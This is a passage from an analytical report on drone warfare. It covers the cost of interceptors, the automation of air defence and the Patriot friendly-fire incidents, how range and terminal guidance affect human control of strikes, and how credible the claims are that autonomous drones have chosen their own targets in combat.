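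Russian figures have a different flaw. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) gives 1,336 as the number of drones fired, while Associated Press' *Russia says its air defenses intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives the same number as intercepted, which would mean Russia stopped every one. Russian officials rarely give details of damage, and President Zelensky claimed at about the same time that Ukrainian strikes had disabled more than 55% of Russia's oil-refining capacity. Nobody has independently verified his claim either, but any such damage would mean that some strikes got through.

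Even so, the growth is clear. In March 2026 a claim of 389 drones downed overnight was the highest of the war until then. Russia claimed 1,110 on 20 September and later 1,214, of which 613 had flown towards the Moscow region, according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia says record 1,214 Ukrainian drones struck 20 regions overnight*. Moscow's mayor said that most were stopped far out and that 231 were destroyed on the approach to the city, which is how a layered defence should work. Arab News' *Russia says downed more than 1,000 Ukrainian drones* reports claims of more than 1,200 and 1,017 on consecutive nights. Raids of that size two nights running test how fast crews can restock as well as how many drones they can engage at once.

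### Price against price

Scharre puts the cost of a Shahed drone at $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and that of a Patriot missile at $4 million. The newer interceptors are far cheaper.

| Interceptor | Price | Against a $35,000 drone | Against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times the price | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
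| Merops | $15,000 | Less than half | 2.1 times |

The first line of the table may understate the cost of using Patriots. According to Lewis, Duitsman and Lair's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026), crews in the Iran war seem to have fired two interceptors at one target on several occasions, which doubles the cost. But Gulf states did not fire Patriots at every drone. Analysts in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026) estimate that an average interception costs 20 times as much as the drone, or about $700,000 for a $35,000 drone.

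The cost of firing a Patriot at a Shahed should be weighed against the value of whatever the drone would have hit, so Scharre is too simple on the economics when he calls such a shot a Pyrrhic victory. A $4 million missile that saves a $300 million radar aircraft is a bargain, and one that saves a block of flats may be worth firing at any price. Scharre's argument about stocks is stronger. By his account, the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles in the war, and replacing them will take years. Drones that use up the Patriots open the way for ballistic missiles, as Rogers noted of earlier attacks, and little else can stop those missiles. Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026), written in the war's first week, reported calls for cheaper layers of defence for this reason.

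If an interceptor such as the Merops costs less than the drone it hits, a country can buy enough of them, and its defence is then limited by how many people it has to use them.

### Who fires when the time runs out

If 80 drones arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the crew with ten minutes' warning has seven and a half seconds per drone. More officers and screens help, up to a point. A fast anti-ship missile gives the crew less warning. One that flies at 300 metres per second and appears over the horizon 20 km away hits about 67 seconds later.

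Navies automated their defences decades ago because of missiles like that. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for about the last two kilometres, can find and track an object, classify it as a threat and fire without a further order. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets a captain set rules in advance about the speed, height and heading of a threat. In its most automatic setting, it fires at anything that fits those rules unless somebody stops it. Patriot batteries on land have a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer classifies tracks and an operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the computer also fires and the operator can only intervene. All three are autonomous weapon systems in their automatic modes, with the crew on the loop.

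Interceptor drones are too new to have a settled pattern of use. Many of Ukraine's are fast FPV drones, each with its own pilot. That works against a few drones at a time, but against a few hundred the defender runs out of pilots. The obvious remedy is terminal guidance, which Merops has for when jamming cuts its links. One person could then launch several interceptors in quick succession and still choose each target. Letting the interceptors pick their own targets within an area of sky would reduce the number of operators needed even further. Defenders also depend on data links as much as attackers do. Associated Press reports that Ukraine blamed new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, for weakening its air defences.

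Against a saturation attack by slow drones, the defence must automate tracking, sorting and the matching of interceptors to targets, because nobody can do that by hand for 200 objects. The decision to fire can therefore stay with a person, since ten minutes is long enough for a commander to establish that no friendly or civilian aircraft are in a sector and release the weapons for that sector, which takes one decision instead of 80. Missiles leave much less time for this, and Iran sent drones and missiles together.

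### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The invasion of Iraq showed how automatic air defence can misidentify friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery was guarding against ballistic missiles, and its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The operators sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF), but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

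A person approved that shot, so there was a human in the loop, but almost everything that person knew came from the machine. The ministry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poorer picture of the air traffic than they should have had. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

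The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked onto his aircraft, fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it. Nobody was hurt. Then on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, nobody at the battery gave an order to fire. After the Tornado, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a missile track appeared, the crew's superiors told them to make the launchers ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it launched at once.

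In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's record. The operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the board noted that Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It recommended involving the operators more.

Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, an error rate that would look excellent in a laboratory test. But with so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even that rate led to three deaths. A defender facing a saturation raid has hundreds of real targets and, if commanders have cleared the sky, very few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Using the same automatic mode could therefore be sensible during such a raid, even if it would be reckless in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

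### Friendly fire in 2026, with people at the controls

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the case said they suspected a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. They said the leading theory was no longer a ground battery, like those that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A former US fighter pilot found this perplexing, because a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply is supposed to identify the aircraft visually.

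Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had caused the confusion by raiding a US base in Kuwait in two old F-5 fighters (Binnie, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, 2026), though they have an interest in taking the credit. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the loss simply as friendly fire.

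In December 2024, during operations against the Houthis, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg also mistook an American F/A-18 for a threat and shot it down as it came in to land on its carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Neither this case nor the one over Kuwait is known to have involved a machine that fired by itself.

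### Is defensive autonomy a special case?

Many people who want to restrict autonomous weapons would exempt air defence, and they have good reasons. The target is a munition, so destroying it kills nobody, and its movement usually distinguishes it from anything else. The defensive weapon stays in one place, watched by a crew who know what is around it. The people that crew is protecting can die while the weapon waits for approval to fire. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, supervised systems that defend bases and ships against saturation attacks do not need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

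But this argument holds only if the computer is right that a radar track is an incoming weapon. In 2003 the two "missiles" were aircraft with three men aboard. Cheap drones make such mistakes more likely, because something flying at 180 km per hour could also be a light aircraft or a helicopter, whereas a ballistic missile looks like nothing else in the sky. The moral exemption for defensive systems was developed for targets that software can recognise fairly easily, but saturation attacks increasingly consist of targets that are harder to identify.

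Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger, as Kuwait and the Gettysburg show. The worst case was a human decision in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The fair comparison is between software and frightened people with a minute to decide, and experiments on over-trust suggest that those people may simply accept the software's output.

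Closing the airspace helps more than either. Russia's aviation authority restricted flights at three Moscow airports and in 18 other cities during the 1,214-drone raid, and two airliners from Istanbul had to turn back. Closure is disruptive and expensive, but it clears away most of the aircraft that could be shot down by mistake before any weapon fires, and the person who orders it has time to think. It doesn't protect friendly military aircraft, which have to fly during a raid.

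Debris from intercepted drones can still endanger people on the ground. A photograph in Horowitz and Kahn's article shows a fire that debris started in an industrial zone in Fujairah on 3 March. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, collected a press report of debris falling from another interception in the UAE. Eight people, including a Nepali citizen, were killed in the country in the first five weeks.

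A Patriot interceptor probably caused the explosion over a residential area of Bahrain that injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes on 9 March. The US military said that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood. Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters that Bahrain's government acknowledged a Patriot's involvement twelve days after the explosion, but said the missile had intercepted a drone. Lewis and colleagues used a video to trace the missile, with "moderate-to-high confidence", to an American battery 7 km away. They calculated that it exploded no more than about 240 metres above the ground. There was no crater or drone wreckage, and fragments had carried on in the missile's direction of flight. They think the battery most likely fired two missiles at a target and the second malfunctioned, but they also consider two other explanations, a real low-flying drone and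 a false radar echo.

No public evidence shows whether an operator or the computer fired the missile. The difference may not matter much to the residents, because a crew member who pressed the button would have accepted the same risk. The missile was probably a PAC-2, an older Patriot type whose warhead weighs 84 kg, compared with 50 kg for the Shahed's. Over a city, shooting down a drone at rooftop height can be as dangerous as missing it, and a rule for automatic fire based only on what the target is, and not on what lies beneath it, will lead to the wrong decision in such cases.

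## How do longer range and better precision change human control?

Air-defence crews have to decide quickly because the incoming weapon is already close. The attacker's decision to strike, by contrast, may be hours old when the warhead arrives, because a long-range drone can spend most of a night in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Disruption* (2026), an editorial from an American airpower association, attributes the exposure of air bases to a combination of range, precision, volume and low cost. Range affects human control by putting time and distance between a decision and its result, while precision affects how closely the result matches the decision.

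### The age of a decision

A Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, takes about eight hours to reach a target 1,500 km away at 185 km per hour, the speed given in Hindustan Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. A fuel depot will still be there, but a convoy driving at 50 km per hour could be anywhere within 400 km of where it started. That circle covers about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain, and doubling the flight time would quadruple it. Roads narrow the area a good deal, but this doesn't help a drone that carries one fixed set of coordinates.

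Even a depot can change significantly during a long flight. A drone launched at midnight arrives just after eight in the morning, when the full day shift may have replaced a few night guards. Planners can allow for shift times, but nobody can predict eight hours ahead that a crowd will gather at the gate.

The decision to strike also comes before the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes how Ukrainians prepare for a mission with the Lyutyi, a long-range attack drone. The operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he doesn't know, which draws on satellite images and radar data. Because the images are older than the plan, the age of a decision should be measured from the last time anyone looked at the target, which may be long before launch.

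Faster drones spend less time in flight. The table uses the speeds and ranges in the Hindustan Times article, with the jet-powered models flying their maximum range.

| Drone | Speed | Distance | Flight time | Distance a convoy covers meanwhile at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | 185 km/h | 1,500 km | 8 h 6 min | 405 km |
| Geran-3 | 330 km/h | 600 km | 1 h 49 min | 91 km |
| Geran-4 | 500 km/h | 850 km | 1 h 42 min | 85 km |
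| Geran-5 | 600 km/h | 1,000 km | 1 h 40 min | 83 km |

Some of these are top speeds, so real flights take longer. In NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, Bondar puts the Geran-4's cruising speed at 300 to 400 km per hour, at which its flight would take two to three hours. At either speed, a convoy has time to drive far out of reach, so hitting a moving target requires a person or a machine to make decisions after launch.

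### Why the pilot's link gives out

A pilot could make that late decision if the radio link held. *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an essay from the defence news site The War Zone, explains that ordinary drone radios need a clear line of sight, which usually limits the pilot to a dozen miles or so, and often much less among hills or buildings. Jamming shortens the link further. According to CSIS, Ukrainian long-range drones must cross a strip of electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border, and Russian forces also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres. The portable jammers cut the pilot off in the last few seconds, when a closer look at the target would be most useful.

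An attacker who can't rely on the link to the drone can choose the target before launch or let software choose it in flight. Terminal guidance is a compromise, since it needs the link only until a person has marked the target.

A pilot can still fly a drone at long range. The Lyutyi flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual, even against targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operator stays in contact with the drone.

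### Finding the way without satellites

Drones that lose satellite navigation can navigate by the view of the ground instead. The American Tomahawk cruise missile has done this for decades, using a computer to compare sensor scans of the terrain with stored images and correct its course. Ukrainian long-range drones use a cheaper version, with satellite pictures and terrain data loaded before the flight. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes smaller drones that spot landmarks on the way.

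Another method, visual odometry, needs no stored map. The computer measures how the ground shifts from one camera frame to the next and adds up these shifts, though small errors accumulate. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked up too few distinct features from higher up. The company says it has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

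Both methods let a drone work out where it is, but they don't choose what it attacks. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*, relays a monitoring channel's report that the Geran-5 can steer by images of the terrain, which Ukrainian officials have not confirmed. The Russian military expert Yuri Knutov goes further in the Hindustan Times article, saying that machine vision linked to a digital terrain map lets the drone identify and select targets autonomously. The map would help with navigation, but selecting a target also requires software that recognises objects. If the channel's report is right, Russia has made the Geran-5 harder to jam, but it is still unclear whether a person or software picks the drone's targets.

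### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its terminal guidance works. A pilot found a moving lorry in the video and flipped a switch, which put a red square around the lorry and handed control to the software. One algorithm followed the lorry while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the outline. In a widely used rival system, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly if the link still works. The pilot chooses the target from outside the range of its jammer, so losing contact no longer ends the attack.

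CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with companies, some of which sell the systems. Interviewees from several organisations agreed on them, but they want more of these drones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of strikes. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right only for pilots who began near 20%. The success rate would have risen at least sevenfold for pilots who began at 10%, and by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7 for highly skilled pilots, who already succeeded 30–50% of the time.

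Drones with AI guidance were also scarce when CSIS did its research. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of its total, and the units that received them may not have been typical. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted the share to reach at least half in 2025.

A strike can succeed without hitting the exact aim point. Operators told CSIS they expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, which is enough to hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Some manufacturers claim greater precision. One says its product locks on from a kilometre away, strikes within about 90 cm of the aim point and can follow a vehicle at 64 km per hour.

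Longer lock-on distances also increase the time between the pilot's decision and the strike. CSIS says that the range of target recognition has increased from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. A fast FPV drone at 40 metres per second covers 300 metres in under eight seconds but takes 50 seconds to cover two kilometres. In that time a person can walk 70 metres, enough to reach the vehicle after the pilot has marked it.

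### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy means hitting the point someone aimed at, while discrimination in war means aiming at a military target and not a civilian one. Horowitz and Kahn write in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that a Shahed will hit what it is aimed at unless somebody shoots it down. That describes its accuracy, and it holds whether the Shahed is aimed at a barracks or a hospital.

To illustrate how the two interact, suppose pilots aim at the right object nine times in ten, and terminal guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75% without changing how well they choose targets.

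| Attack | Right object hit | Wrong object hit | Missed or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drones without guidance | 13.5 | 1.5 | 85 |
| 100 drones with guidance | 67.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 20 drones with guidance | 13.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

If the attacker keeps sending 100 drones, better accuracy multiplies hits on both the right and the wrong targets by five. If he wants only the same damage as before, he can send 20, and the number of warheads that go astray falls from 85 to five. That would greatly benefit civilians nearby, but it depends on the attacker sending fewer drones, and production figures from Russia and Ukraine suggest that neither side has responded to better accuracy by doing so.

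Better accuracy also makes it worthwhile for software to pick single targets, since there is little point in choosing one lorry if the weapon will probably miss it. The camera and processor that let a cheap drone hit a lorry can also search for one. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs about $50 to $100, and the company hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch a drone and give it a point on the map. However, CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to strike.

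Recognising an object correctly doesn't settle whether to attack it. The software with the claimed 90 cm precision can identify infantry, tanks and air defences, and also civilian cars and minivans. Those last two categories could help an operator avoid civilians or find them. Software that chose its own targets would need a setting for how certain a match must be before it strikes. TWZ points out that an army in a desperate war might set this low to get more attacks, while one under pressure to protect civilians might set it high. Someone would then make part of the human decision before the mission, by entering that number.

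### How pilots regained the link

Since 2025, engineers have been restoring live control over longer distances. Fibre-optic cable used to limit FPV drones to about 20 km, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russia has introduced cable-guided drones that relay signals to other drones up to 60 km away.

For a while, satellite links let pilots control drones from much further away. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian forces began fitting Starlink terminals to cheap Molniya drones in late 2025 and to the larger BM-35 in January 2026. Serhiy "Flash" Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on drones and electronic warfare, put the BM-35's range at up to 500 km. Live video let pilots attack lorries and fuel tankers on a highway deep behind the front.

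On 1 February SpaceX, the American company that runs Starlink, restricted the terminals at Ukraine's request. Russian pilots had relied on Starlink to regain control over distant drones, and they lost much of that control. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia area soon reported fewer FPV attacks. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of what Starlink had provided.

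Russia's main substitute is the mesh network, in which each drone passes signals on to its neighbours. If defenders shoot one down, the others can carry the signal by another route. In April 2026, *Окупанти використовують mesh-мережі для керування дронами в реальному часі*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, cited an earlier report that roughly one Shahed in five could take commands in flight.

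Each relay adds delay, which limits how many can be chained together. In Focus' *РФ дистанционно управляет "Шахедами", летящими на Киев и Полтаву*, Beskrestnov said in April that Russia could use no more than two or three, and he calculated a range of about 200 km. An analysis that the Kyiv Independent cited in October put the limit at 150 to 175 km from the last ground station. Delay matters more as drones get faster. With a two-second lag, a Geran-2 flies about 100 metres before its pilot sees where it was, and a Geran-5 at top speed flies more than 300 metres. This gives pilots of jet drones a reason to want terminal guidance even when nobody is jamming the link.

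Operators have guided Shaheds towards more kinds of targets as the technology has improved. After an early attack on a moving train, Beskrestnov said in Defence Blog's *Shahed drones with cameras target moving train in Ukraine* that live control of Shaheds against moving targets was "very limited". He expected attacks on railways and convoys because a single pickup wasn't worth a 50 kg warhead. An expert in Rzheutska's *Russia steps up drone attacks on Ukraine's railways* (2026) said that trains are slow and follow known routes, and that Russian pilots would watch a line and wait for one to appear. By April 2026, Ukraine's Air Force had reported that operators were also guiding Shaheds towards cars and mobile air-defence crews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars and troops* (2026).

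Live control has not protected civilians. On 27 January 2026, three Shaheds hit a passenger train near Barvinkove and killed at least five people. KEYT reported that Beskrestnov thought a pilot had probably guided the strike on the middle of the moving train. Five days later, drones hit a bus carrying miners near Ternivka, killing at least 12. Beskrestnov said the attackers had controlled those drones through a mesh network. If he is right about both attacks, the operators had live video of a train and a bus and struck them anyway, though the video may not have shown who was inside.

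When a jet-powered Geran-5 struck a business centre in Kyiv in September, a second drone circled almost three kilometres above it, relaying the control signal and filming the attack. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* reports strikes on schools, supermarkets and medical facilities. Some of those buildings may have been hit by mistake or by damaged drones, but poor accuracy does not easily explain a pattern of such hits. Some jet drones may not have a pilot. A headline on UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026) cites Beskrestnov as saying that an autonomous guidance system was hitting the city "at random" in December.

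### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases as far away as Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The drones flew only a short distance because they were launched from lorries near each base. With the drones launched so close, a mobile-phone link let a pilot thousands of kilometres away see a bomber moments before striking it. Ordinary long-range drones of the time could not give a pilot that view.

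Some decisions behind the attack were therefore made long before others. Planning took 18 months, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), and planners chose the airfields and types of aircraft well in advance. They also studied old bombers in Ukrainian museums to find weak points. Operators could wait to choose a particular aircraft until a drone was over the runway, at least while its link worked.

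The released footage is good evidence that pilots made most of those choices. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, notes that the drones flew at about 10 metres per second, though their frames could reach 40, and that one landed on a bomber's wing. People fly this way when the connection is slow. He adds that autonomous drones would not have needed to take off at intervals, and that 20 launched together would have left the guards no time to react. Weaver runs a company that develops cheap autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what software did. An executive interviewed by Scripps News also concluded from the screens that pilots had taken over near the targets, although his company sells counter-drone technology.

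The role of software beyond the autopilot is less clear. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) repeats reports that Ukraine used the museum aircraft to train AI to hit weak spots. CSIS judged that software probably helped with aiming, partly because the drones struck points that planners had marked on photographs. But pilots who had studied the same photographs could have hit those points without aiming software.

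In its statement about the drones that lost their signal, quoted by Janes, the Ukrainian security service also said that the warhead went off automatically after contact with a "specifically designated target". The service didn't say who designated the target, or when. A person may have chosen it, either a pilot who marked the bomber before the link failed or a planner who loaded its position before launch. Or the software may have picked any aircraft that matched its training images. No public evidence shows which happened, and nobody has published how many drones lost contact.

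The attack probably destroyed or damaged fewer aircraft than the 41 Ukraine claimed. Janes compared video with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. A total of 22, including the possible cases, would be impressive for small drones. The hit rate can't be calculated from that total, because several drones may have struck the same aircraft and the drones meant for a fifth base exploded on the way.

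### Does precision strengthen control or displace it?

Precision arguably strengthens control because an accurate weapon leaves less to luck. In Spider's Web, pilots could aim at a fuel tank on a particular bomber and often hit it. With terminal guidance, jamming in the last few hundred metres no longer sends a drone somewhere nobody chose. If an operator in the Kyiv strikes aimed at the business centre and hit it, he too had excellent control over the weapon. Precision gives more power to whoever aims, but it protects civilians only if that person wants to avoid them and can recognise them.

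TWZ expects precision to displace the pilot instead. It argues that the link to the pilot costs money, reveals the drone's presence and can fail, so an army that lets cheap drones choose their own targets could field more of them than one that insists on human approval. Part of this argument is out of date. Russia now networks drones over large areas, which TWZ thought was far beyond most armed forces, using radios whose basic principle a RAND researcher described to the Kyiv Independent as "15-year-old consumer technology". Armies are still under pressure to automate. Russia's loss of Starlink showed how suddenly remote control can disappear, and Ukraine prepared a software fallback even for an operation built around its best pilots.

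A third position is that the effect depends on whether the target moves. A planner's choice of a depot can remain sound for eight hours, and a more accurate drone simply carries it out. An attack on a convoy needs a late decision by either a pilot or a machine. The attacks on Ukrainian trains fit this position well, because Russia began hitting moving trains after it added cameras and radios to its drones. But Russia still used a pilot against the business centre in Kyiv, which was a fixed target. Live control also lets an operator choose which part of a building to hit, or change the route to avoid defences.

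Human control depends not only on whether the target could move, but also on whether anything else relevant to the decision could change between the last check and the impact, and whether anyone could still respond. If a planner checks a depot 50 km away just before launch, a Geran-2 will reach it in about a quarter of an hour, which leaves little time for anything to change. If the flight to the same depot takes eight hours, the day shift may be arriving when the drone hits. The coordinates may still be accurate, but the planner might no longer choose to strike.

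## Which autonomous drones have been used in war?

Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to want a drone that picks its target on arrival, because it would not need a radio link or depend on what a planner knew eight hours earlier. Both have probably tried one. But most public claims of such use rest on a single witness with a stake in the claim, or on wreckage that shows what a drone was capable of but not whether it chose its own target.

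Each case below gets one of three grades. *Documented* means someone outside the warring parties has examined evidence that software selected the target. *Partly documented* means physical evidence exists but comes from one side in the war. *Claimed* means someone has described the event without producing evidence others could check.

### From the Harpy to the Saker Scout

There is no dispute about how Israel's Harpy works. Its crew sets a search area and a list of radar types before launch. The drone circles over the area and dives on the transmitter when its receiver picks up a radar on the list. Because the drone selects the particular radar itself, it is an autonomous weapon system by almost any definition. It detects only radio signals, so it cannot react to people standing beside the radar.

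The Harpy's use in combat is much less clear. Indian news outlets reported that India sent Harpies against Pakistani air-defence radars in May 2025. Pakistan said the drones it shot down were Harops, a later Israeli type that an operator can steer by camera. India may have used the two together, but only the Harpies would have selected their own targets. One launcher lorry carries 18 Harpies, so an army could have fired a sizeable salvo of self-targeting weapons decades ago, but there is no public record of anyone doing so.

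The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead, became famous because of two sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The report covered fighting in 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that these systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

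The panel did not write that a drone had killed someone autonomously, though newspapers soon described the incident as the first such killing. The panel identified nobody killed by a Kargu-2, gave no number of drones and did not explain how it knew what mode they had flown in. Its wording is also ambiguous, because "programmed to" describes a setting, while "remotely engaged" would normally mean that somebody was at the controls. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, also notes that nobody confirmed any deaths at the time. The case should therefore be graded "claimed".

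The Straits Times reports that Israel used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, though how the drones communicated is unclear. Tracking people down involves searching for and identifying them, but the newspaper doesn't say that software chose whom to strike, so the swarm may not have been an autonomous weapon.

The claim about Ukraine's Saker Scout drone involves autonomous target selection, but not a swarm. In 2023 its maker, Saker, said the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. CNAS noted in February 2024 that nobody had independently verified this. Saker had a product to sell, but Ukrainian policy requires a person to confirm targets, so the company was also admitting to something its government says it does not allow. That makes the claim a little more believable than ordinary advertising, but there is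 still no specific strike, date or place to check.

### Russia's V2U

There is better evidence about the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in early 2025, because Ukraine has recovered several. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists what Ukrainian military intelligence found inside the drone: an Nvidia Jetson Orin (a small commercial computer for running AI software), an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese parts. The V2U navigates by stored photographs of the terrain, which the Ukrainians attribute to their jamming of satellite navigation.

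Those findings mostly concern navigation, but the agency also concluded that the computer enabled the drone to choose targets. Ukrainians later noticed a change that is further evidence of machine selection. According to Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist who has written an overview of autonomous drones in the war, the versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so no operator could have controlled them in flight.

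Removing the radio rules out a pilot, but it doesn't prove that software chose the target, since the original Shahed has no link to a pilot either. The V2U's coloured wings, which set the order in which the drones attack, don't prove it either. Public accounts don't make clear what that order refers to. It may refer to particular objects that planners had already found in photographs, in which case people selected the targets. It may instead refer to kinds of object, such as "launchers first, lorries second", which the drones had to find and select themselves. The V2U's ability to select targets is partly documented, but no public account shows it selecting one in a particular attack.

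Similar claims are now made about larger drones. A Ukrainian major general reported that air-defence units in the Sumy region had intercepted an MS001, another Russian drone with a Jetson Orin, which can perform 67 trillion operations per second. That speed doesn't show what the computer does on the drone. A study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, cites Ukrainian intelligence on drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose objects to attack. It states more firmly that terminal guidance can continue after the operator loses the link. Its introduction describes jet drones and missiles that hunt without any human involvement as a future development.

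### Small Ukrainian swarms

The use of Ukrainian swarms in combat is better documented, though in the cases described in any detail, a person picked the target. Besides Swarmer, suppliers with systems in the field include Sine Engineering, a Lviv company whose Pasika ("apiary") system handles communication, navigation and route planning for FPV drones. The Straits Times reports that the drones fly to a set area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator identifies targets and orders them to strike.

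A drone operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, said that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones flown one at a time. His account is useful because he is describing his own work and not selling the product, but it is evidence about speed, not about whether the drones selected their own targets. McAuliffe mentions a November 2025 strike in which a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link and still hit a Russian tank. That strike isn't evidence of machine selection either, because a person had chosen the tank beforehand.

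In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms. The Straits Times cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that Ukraine had once tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers. He made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist published it in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

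According to Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. In that mode they were to attack anything the recognition software found in a defined area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Crews later sent piloted drones to look and reported a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

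If this account is accurate, the attack was an area search in the full sense, in which people chose the area and the software chose whom to kill there. But the evidence is poor. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal notes that nobody has released video of the attack or anything else showing the drones at work. The conclusion rests on an inspection of the area afterwards. On a front full of artillery and piloted drones, finding two bodies and a burnt lorry does not show what hit them, unless someone had checked the same spot just before the launch. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not present.

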